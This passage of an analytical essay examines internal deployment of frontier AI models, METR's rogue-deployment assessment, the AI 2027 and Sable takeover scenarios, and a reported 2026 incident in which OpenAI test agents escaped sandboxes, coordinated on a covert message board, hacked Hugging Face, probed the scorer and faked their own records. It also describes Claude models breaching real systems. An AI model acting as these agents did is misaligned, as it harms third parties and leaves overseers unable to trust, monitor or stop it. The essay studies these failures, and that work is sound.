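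The gap was six weeks if partner organisations count as outsiders, and fifteen if only the general public does. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written about four months after internal use began, noted that Anthropic still hadn't released Mythos Preview itself to the public.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gave reasons to expect longer gaps before release. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, considers AI researchers a developer's scarcest and most valuable resource. A model that can do their work may be worth more to the company used internally than sold as a product, and keeping it inside also hides it from competitors. In the full report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggested that companies might keep some of their most advanced systems internal for as long as they use them.

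Competition pushes companies to release models soon after training them, because training a large model is expensive and a company that holds one back may lose customers to a rival with something similar. But a company can relieve this pressure by selling a weaker model. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was less capable. Governments can also affect timing. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the US government restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and put export controls on Claude Fable.

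So far the gaps that outsiders know about have lasted weeks or months, but outsiders could easily miss a longer one. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that very little was publicly known about how companies used their models internally.

### Weaker safeguards and wider access

Apollo warned that staff might use a model before anyone had assessed it thoroughly, and discover its abilities through everyday work instead of formal tests. The model might also have permission to run commands, change the company's code and use its infrastructure. Apollo worried most that AI systems might start using other AI systems, which could remove people from the process.

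"Weaker safeguards" can mean two things. One is that researchers have switched off a filter that refuses questions about making a biological weapon, which they have to do to find out whether the model could help with one. The filter protects the public from malicious users, and switching it off doesn't make the model harder to control. The other is that the model has wide access to the company's systems, which matters more to an argument about agents. Wide access makes the model harder to control because an agent that makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions can then do more damage.

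In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked developers what they required before a model went into broad internal use. One company had no formal risk management requirements, while another required the same effort as for outside release. One finished its external safety tests before broad internal use began, and another finished them afterwards. OpenAI said it would require extra safeguards during development for any model that reached its highest risk level, or that it expected to reach that level, whether or not it released the model. It said it had no such model at the time.

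Companies have tightened their rules since then. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal use begins, along with automatic checks that can block some actions as they happen. OpenAI now requires a review before a system moves from research to internal use.

Developers can also reply that they can watch a model better inside the company than anywhere else. They own the computers, can keep every record and can stop a job without asking a customer. Mythos Preview offers some support for this, since monitoring of internal use caught behaviour that Anthropic's 24-hour check had missed. But the company's staff were working with the model while it behaved that way. Close monitoring helps developers discover a bad action sooner, which is enough for most mistakes but not for one that nobody can undo.

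### AI that does AI research

Apollo's main fear was a loop in which each model helps to build a more capable one, which then takes over as the researcher. If one of these models secretly pursued its own goals, it would be helping to train its successor. It could also spread through the company's systems until people could no longer remove it.

The first half of this has begun. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively gave AI most of the credit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be to account for this.

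Progress comes from using more computing power and from finding methods that get more out of it. If the two contribute equally and computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods account for two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Because it is unclear how much of the speedup comes from AI, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

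Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done. Researchers must do 4 times as much work to double the rate and 9 times as much to triple it. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that the present figure was about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

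The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. In April, Anthropic calculated that doubling the speed of progress would take a fortyfold gain in productivity. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is within the range of roughly 1.3 to 3 that Mowshowitz gives for METR's estimate. The staff's reports therefore fit both calculations, and they may also be inaccurate. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because few people took it and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

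Faster research can widen the gap between internal and public models even if the delay before release stays the same. Suppose a company always releases its models three months after its staff get them. If research becomes twice as fast, those three months contain as much progress as six months used to, so public models are twice as far behind the internal ones.

However, the company could release models sooner. If it cut the delay to six weeks when research doubled in speed, the public would be no further behind than before. Whether it could do this depends on what it does during the delay. AI can speed up some safety tests, but it can't speed up a partner organisation that needs a month to repair its software, or a government that wants time to decide.

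### What outsiders can see

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of what might go wrong with Mythos Preview, on the day it announced the model. Staff had already been using the model for six weeks. Three days after publication, the company clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system as readers might have thought. Outsiders trying to judge how well Anthropic could monitor its own models had to rely entirely on the company's wording.

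Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks secrecy is only part of the difficulty. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test could mean that the model is well behaved or that it learned in training to do well on such tests.

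Outsiders have seen steadily more during 2026, though. METR reviewed the February report and judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, read the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. For the assessment of how much AI speeds up research, METR had much deeper access and the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants governments to require every leading AI company to have embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.

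These arrangements are still slow, and companies still control much of what the public learns. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, which was slightly longer than the public had waited for Fable 5. In its companion assessment, METR quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, but the same information is the evidence an outsider would most need.

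### AI 2027 and the story of Sable

Two well-known scenarios describe how people might lose control of an AI system inside a company. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional developer through a series of models. As *Beware delaying public deployment* summarises it, in late 2027 a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goals are not the ones people wanted. By December Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human, and the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. Only the company and a few senior officials have watched this happen, because the models available to the public are months behind. In 2030 a descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity. The scenario also has a happier ending, in which the developer slows down in time.

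The darker ending depends on three assumptions. The first is that research keeps accelerating once AI does all of it, without running short of computing power for experiments. The second is that Agent-4 has goals of its own and can pass something like them on to Agent-5 without anyone noticing and correcting it. The third is that the few people who know carry on regardless. There is some evidence for the first, since Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. There is much less evidence about the second, because a model can be excellent at research without having a plan for its successor.

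Yudkowsky and Soares tell the other story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic has a new AI, Sable, which has a long-term memory and does most of its thinking in a form that people can't read. Galvanic runs it overnight on about 200,000 processors to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. With that much computing power, Sable becomes capable enough to work out that it would get more of what it wants free of the company, and it hides this from Galvanic. It later escapes, and eventually everyone dies.

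The Sable scenario depends on a more sudden change than *AI 2027* does. One night of heavy use has to make Sable much more capable than anything Galvanic has tested. The change comes from running an existing model on more processors rather than from a training run. A developer that tested every snapshot during training could still miss it if its tests used less computing power than its staff did.

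The story also depends on Sable's reasoning being unreadable, but METR found that, in early 2026, the best models at four leading companies couldn't do long chains of reasoning without writing them out in ordinary language. Sable's makers would have been much more likely to notice the plan if Sable had written it in English. Developers could lose this advantage by changing how they design models.

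Agent-4 and Sable were already choosing actions and pursuing results when the trouble started, so neither scenario shows a tool turning into an agent. The change is in whether people can still manage them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that OpenAI's agents broke loose inside the company in May 2026, well before they hacked other firms in July. This supports the claim that trouble can start inside a developer, and it happened without anything like Sable's sudden leap in ability.

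### METR's search for rogue deployments

The best evidence about internal use comes from a pilot exercise that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might start extra copies of itself on the company's computers and leave them running after its own job had ended.

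Moody objects to calling AI agents "rogue" because the word makes them sound human. This objection mostly doesn't apply to METR's definition, which depends on what the agents are doing and on what people know and have allowed. An agent could meet the definition without resenting its makers or wanting freedom.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public report after the companies decided which private facts it could disclose. It assessed whole companies instead of single models so that it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing. For example, Anthropic's staff received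 Mythos Preview eight days after the assessment period began. If assessments had been tied to public releases, METR would have had no reason to examine that model until April at the earliest.

METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

**Means** are the harmful actions that agents could take. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises tests of agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

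**Motive** is whether agents might attempt such actions. METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests, and rated each on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or seem to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

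That absence is only partly reassuring, because a rogue deployment can happen without the agent seeking power. An agent that will break rules to finish a job might start unauthorised copies of itself just to finish faster. But an agent with that motive has no reason to keep the copies running once the job is done, or to defend them against attempts to shut them down.

**Opportunity** is whether an attempt would succeed against the company's safeguards. The models did their hardest thinking in readable language, so METR expected monitoring of their reasoning to work. Real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, although their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors and found weaknesses, but METR judged that those weaknesses would be very hard for current models to exploit.

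METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. The agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Months before that summer's incidents became public, agents were plausibly able to start something their makers hadn't approved, though the company would have stopped them if it had tried. But a company has to suspect something before it investigates, and a rogue deployment is by definition one that nobody knows about or nobody has permitted. A small one that did no visible damage might therefore last longer than its poor defences suggest.

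METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public finding out. Companies could redact or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. To keep good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided comparing companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the result. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

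These limits mostly make the assessment more likely to understate a problem than to exaggerate it, because the assessor depends on its subjects' goodwill. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore harder to dismiss than the finding that large ones were not, though METR stands by both. METR also expected agents to become able to start much more robust rogue deployments within months, so the result may soon be out of date.

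METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In November, its front page listed the assessment of Anthropic and an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but no second report of this kind. Those two examine single companies in more depth, but they can't show whether agents across the industry have become harder to shut down since March.

### Whether an earlier release would help

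*Beware delaying public deployment* argues, with some hesitation, that if the danger begins inside the company, holding a model back from the public could make matters worse. The AI that does a company's research shapes the goals of the next AI, so by the time a model capable of taking over reaches the public, the decisive mistake may have been made several models earlier. Delay also keeps outside researchers from studying the best models, gives a few people sole use of them, and leaves everyone else less prepared. The essay recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows its research and internal use. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

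Release has its own dangers. Mythos Preview, for example, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. The essay replies that the risk of a catastrophe from models at this level is quite low. That may be true, but a wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks would justify a few weeks' delay even if it weren't a catastrophe in the essay's sense.

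Release also helps competitors, who can use the model for their own research or train their models on its answers, and the essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. It also concedes that an AI would need greater abilities to take over from inside a company than after release, when it would have far more people and computers to work with. Anthropic's August report, by contrast, rates catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for kinds of misalignment that are already known to Anthropic or that appear only in certain situations. Both judgements can be right if current models are dangerous mainly because of their access inside the company, and later ones mainly because of how many people rely on them.

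The argument against delay is strongest when the developer continues its research at full speed while the public waits. Amodei addresses this by proposing that a company that has developed a significantly more capable model shouldn't be allowed to use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants a longer period. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that such a rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The rule would also let a company release a model before using it for research, the order that *Beware delaying public deployment* prefers for models close to automating AI research.

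For now, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland calls this "non-negligible" and estimates that it would postpone full automation by about two weeks if the company kept doing it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait hopelessly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability, the waits would add up to twelve weeks.

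It also matters when the 14 days begin. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but its staff started using Mythos Preview while the model was still in development. If the 14 days had started on 24 February, staff would have been free to use the model for research from 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced it.

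## What happened inside AI companies in 2026

In the most serious known case of AI agents escaping control inside a company, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release safety check would not have caught it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

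Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published an article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a longer technical report. The other account was written by three outside researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' messages and written reasoning to reconstruct what they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

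### Ten weeks from the first message to disclosure

The trouble began while OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning in May and June. It trained one of them, the model behind the later attack, to be persistent and to collaborate. Most agents were supposed to work alone in separate sandboxes, but many used the same service for downloading software packages. On 12 May an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on this service, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, using the service as a message board.

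| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents use the shared service to reach the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down, and OpenAI starts repairs that also erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests build another message board and get back onto the internet |
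| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other systems. Between 13 and 19 July they also got into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Their activity inside OpenAI's systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert on 19 July.

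An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access much earlier, in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 5 July the people in charge of the response still didn't understand how significant the messages were. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders.

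### Tests with no honest way to pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking ability. Each test gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. Retrieving the flag proves that the attack worked. Some flaws can't be used this way, and it isn't always easy to tell which. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken as intended.

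OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI let some of its models reason for much longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The agents that reasoned longest were more likely to join the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the models concluded that some tasks might be impossible, which seems to have motivated them to cheat.

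Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But the benchmark's published description had led them to believe that the scorer would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and nothing they stole from Hugging Face could have raised their scores.

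### How the group worked

About 1,200 agents used the July message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. More than 90% of the agents on the board at the height of the attack joined in. But most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way round their task, so this doesn't show that agents in general would have done the same.

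One agent with a large reasoning budget organised much of the work. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the organiser. The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment, such as announcing a plan and waiting for objections, although one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal.

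Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. An agent near the end of its budget might deliberately crash the program it was supposed to attack so the others could see what happened. Another agent had plenty of budget left, but after the others pressed it, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and agreed to end its run early.

Many agents recognised that they were doing something nobody had authorised. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, but a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation. The second agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found only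 three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that tried.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The faked entries the investigators found were all small experiments. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people, but people rely on the same records when they investigate.

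### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also admits that it did not apply the safeguards from its commercial products to these tests. Wijk and colleagues agree that persistence on seemingly impossible tasks played a part, and they describe in more detail how the agents collaborated, but they did not study how training produced the behaviour.

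The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's shorter article comes close to this view, acknowledging that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag.

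If the agents only wanted answers, a developer could fix the problem by removing the impossible tasks and keeping the solutions out of reach. An agent that studies its examiner is a harder problem, because it could do the same in a safety test. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to replace it.

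The outside investigation has serious limits. The investigators' six days were spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read and summarise most of them. They noticed that it made mistakes and sided too readily with the agents, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

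The investigators couldn't run the research model, and OpenAI decided which period they would examine. That period ended on 13 July, before the agents gained control of OpenAI's research cluster, and the investigators looked at almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. It removed some of the background on how it had trained the model, among other things, though the investigators believed they had disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues add in a footnote that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

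The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate, because they come from the message board's records and the investigators checked a sample against the agents' transcripts. The figures on motive are less reliable, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

### A rise over one training run

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier task attempts using software that reads models' written reasoning. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for things they weren't supposed to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

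Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was on, changed the time and got its reward. OpenAI thinks the messages began in a similar way. It had trained agents to cooperate through an official channel, and some learned to look for other channels when that one wasn't available.

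These results are the best public evidence on whether such a change can happen within one training run, because they follow successive snapshots of a single run. They suggest that it can, and that the change was gradual enough for regular monitoring to detect. But OpenAI published results for only part of the run, and it had adjusted the monitoring software to look for kinds of behaviour it already knew about from July. Some of the rise might also come from a change in the mix of tasks, since OpenAI doesn't say it gave each snapshot the same tasks.

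The rise shows that the tendency to choose forbidden actions increased during training, not that a tool turned into an agent. On 8 May, before any of the messages, an agent with a spreadsheet to fill in found that it couldn't open the links it needed. It spent a long time looking for another solution and tried, without success, to get round the network restrictions, so it was already choosing actions for their effects.

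The agents' behavior changed abruptly in July, during testing rather than training. Within three hours of the first message on the new message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. A developer who tested each snapshot thoroughly, but only one agent at a time, could have missed this change. However, the research model had trained in an environment with an earlier message board, which OpenAI believes made its agents more likely to think of building another.

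### Agents that nobody was managing

The systems in the July incident were agents by most of the definitions that philosophers and AI researchers use. Treating them as if they had beliefs and goals predicts their behaviour well, including the parts that made no sense. An observer who assumed that their goal was to pass, and that they wrongly believed the scorer would read their records, could have predicted that they would keep working after they had the right answer.

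The agents also changed their behaviour when they learned that an action would not have the effect they wanted. Kenton and colleagues use this test to distinguish an agent from a rock in a pipe. The organiser supported the attack on Hugging Face partly because it hoped the company's systems were connected to the program it was supposed to break. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, the organiser seems to have lost interest.

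A measure of goal-directedness would depend heavily on which goal the observer had in mind. "Pass my own task" fits the agents' early behaviour, but "help the group find a way to cheat" is a better fit for the agents that ruined their own chances for the sake of the others. The group as a whole is harder to classify because it kept up projects that outlasted individual members, but its members also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop. Archer and Suhendra would presumably see the agents as continuing a story begun on the message board. That description fits the newcomers that adopted the board's aims better than the few agents that called the attack unethical and left.

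The four conditions for managing a system had mixed results:

- **Knowing.** Individual staff members saw parts of what was happening from late May, but nobody put them together. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, though not in these tests. It later calculated that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
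- **Predicting.** OpenAI had tested the sandbox and expected it to hold. It did not expect isolated agents to find one another, although its own training runs contained examples of them doing so.
- **Correcting.** The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, and they spent days trying to get round this. When OpenAI erased the first message board, it removed the messages but not the tendency to write them, and a new board appeared within days.
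- **Stopping.** This worked once OpenAI tried it, though not all at once. The company began shutting down the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that every system using that family of models was off. On 29 July it found and shut down one more.

METR reported in May that the reasoning of the best models was readable enough for monitoring to work. The July case supports that, but monitoring only helps on tests where it is switched on. The case also shows how much damage agents can do without forming a rogue deployment in the strict sense. OpenAI's staff had started all of these agents and knew they were running, but didn't know what the agents were doing.

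### Later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, an agent doing an information-search task without permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first escape OpenAI had acknowledged since those improvements. OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the repair. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

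By then OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent might also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

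ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta admitted to similar problems after OpenAI did. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

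Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the Claude models behaved badly and were not just unlucky. They had evidence that their surroundings were real, gave it too little weight and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, many of the agents knew that they were attacking a real company and carried on, and many looked for ways to falsify their records. The false instructions explain part of what the Claude models did, but a careful agent would still have stopped when it saw evidence that its surroundings were real.

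On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal tests. During one such test in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

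### A warning shot or a badly run test

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Bengio's *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) describes the year's security incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later, he called for safeguards like those on nuclear weapons (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). Cotra thinks focusing on stronger sandboxes alone is a "losing battle" because she expects agents to be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, to look for whatever holes remain. She wants standards that stop developers from training models to want to cheat, and rules that apply to every company.

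The incident also produced more colourful descriptions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told it as the story of three AI civilisations, two of which ended before the next began. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, objected to humanising the agents this way and thought that OpenAI had encouraged it. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* contrasts the civilisation story with the view of security sceptics, who see an ordinary failure involving weak sandboxes, exposed passwords, excessive permissions and an irresponsible test.

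The sceptics' view has considerable merit. An expert interviewed by Scientific American called the incident an inflection point for AI safety, but also thought that better planning could have limited the breach. OpenAI's own experiments support this view. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and scaffold from its commercial products, the model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. Much of the danger therefore came from how OpenAI had set up the test.

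A hundredfold drop would still leave seven attackers out of 700. Seven agents might never have formed a group, but in July it took only one to find working credentials and share them with the rest. Poor security explains only why the agents could get out. A program that calculates routes would have stayed in the same insecure sandbox indefinitely, because it wouldn't have looked for a way out.

A related view is that the agents did what training had rewarded. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects early reactions, including an argument that ExploitGym was badly designed because cheating was the only way to score on some tasks. The blog accepts this and draws a worrying conclusion. The agents disobeyed their instructions, but if training tasks have similar defects, models will learn that hacking succeeds where honest work fails. OpenAI's later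 findings about its training runs support this. Developers can use those findings to see where the behaviour came from and how to reduce it, but the findings don't make the systems tools, just as a badly designed bonus doesn't mean that an employee who cheats to earn it isn't choosing to cheat.

In July, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, warned that many people were claiming too much by treating the incident as proof that current alignment methods fail. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied those methods to some of the models involved. Later reports only partly settle whether he was right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part on a small scale, though without its usual safeguards. Wijk and colleagues understood that the research model was not one of the versions that developers deliberately leave without safeguards, but OpenAI withheld some details of its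 training. The incident is therefore better evidence of what happens when a company trains a model for persistence and tests it with few protections than of how well alignment works when a company tries hard to achieve it.

Some people doubted the alarm for other reasons. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. Astral Codex Ten replied that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to pause training. That is a good argument against the idea that the attack was made up, but Hutchins was objecting to the tone, and a company can describe a real failure in a flattering way. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm the attack did. Astral Codex Ten compared this to deciding that a hurricane isn't dangerous because its first cloud brought only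 light rain. The comparison assumes worse is coming, which is the point in dispute, although the agents' abilities have been growing.

The September escape is some evidence for Cotra's view, because an agent still found a gap after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes. But the escape involved only one agent and a chatbot, and OpenAI was quicker to notice and disclose it. The company disclosed it after five days, compared with the ten weeks between the first message in May and the announcement in July.

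## Where companies and laws set the threshold

Companies and laws use four thresholds to decide when safeguards must be in place: the amount of computation used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, the start of use inside the company, and release. None of them uses the moment when a system becomes an agent, because nobody can measure it.

Suppose a developer spends 100 days training a research model that it will never release, using 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations in total. On day 60, some of the model's agents get past their sandbox and reach the internet, much as OpenAI's did in 2026. The four triggers would handle this very differently:

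| Trigger | When it acts | What it catches | What it misses | The research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training or early in it | Large models, whatever their purpose | Small but capable models, and anything a model does | Passes the legal figures by day 20, but day 60 changes nothing |
| Measured ability | When somebody runs the tests | Abilities that the developer named in advance | Abilities nobody tested, and what a model tends to do | Caught only if a test has already put it over a threshold |
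| Internal use | When staff start using the model, or at the next periodic report | Models the public never gets | Training and testing, if they don't count as use | Unclear |
| Release | When outsiders get access, or just before | Products | Everything earlier | Missed |

Release is the easiest trigger to enforce because outsiders can see it happen. The other three are meant to apply earlier, and each depends more on what the developer chooses to measure or report.

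### Counting operations

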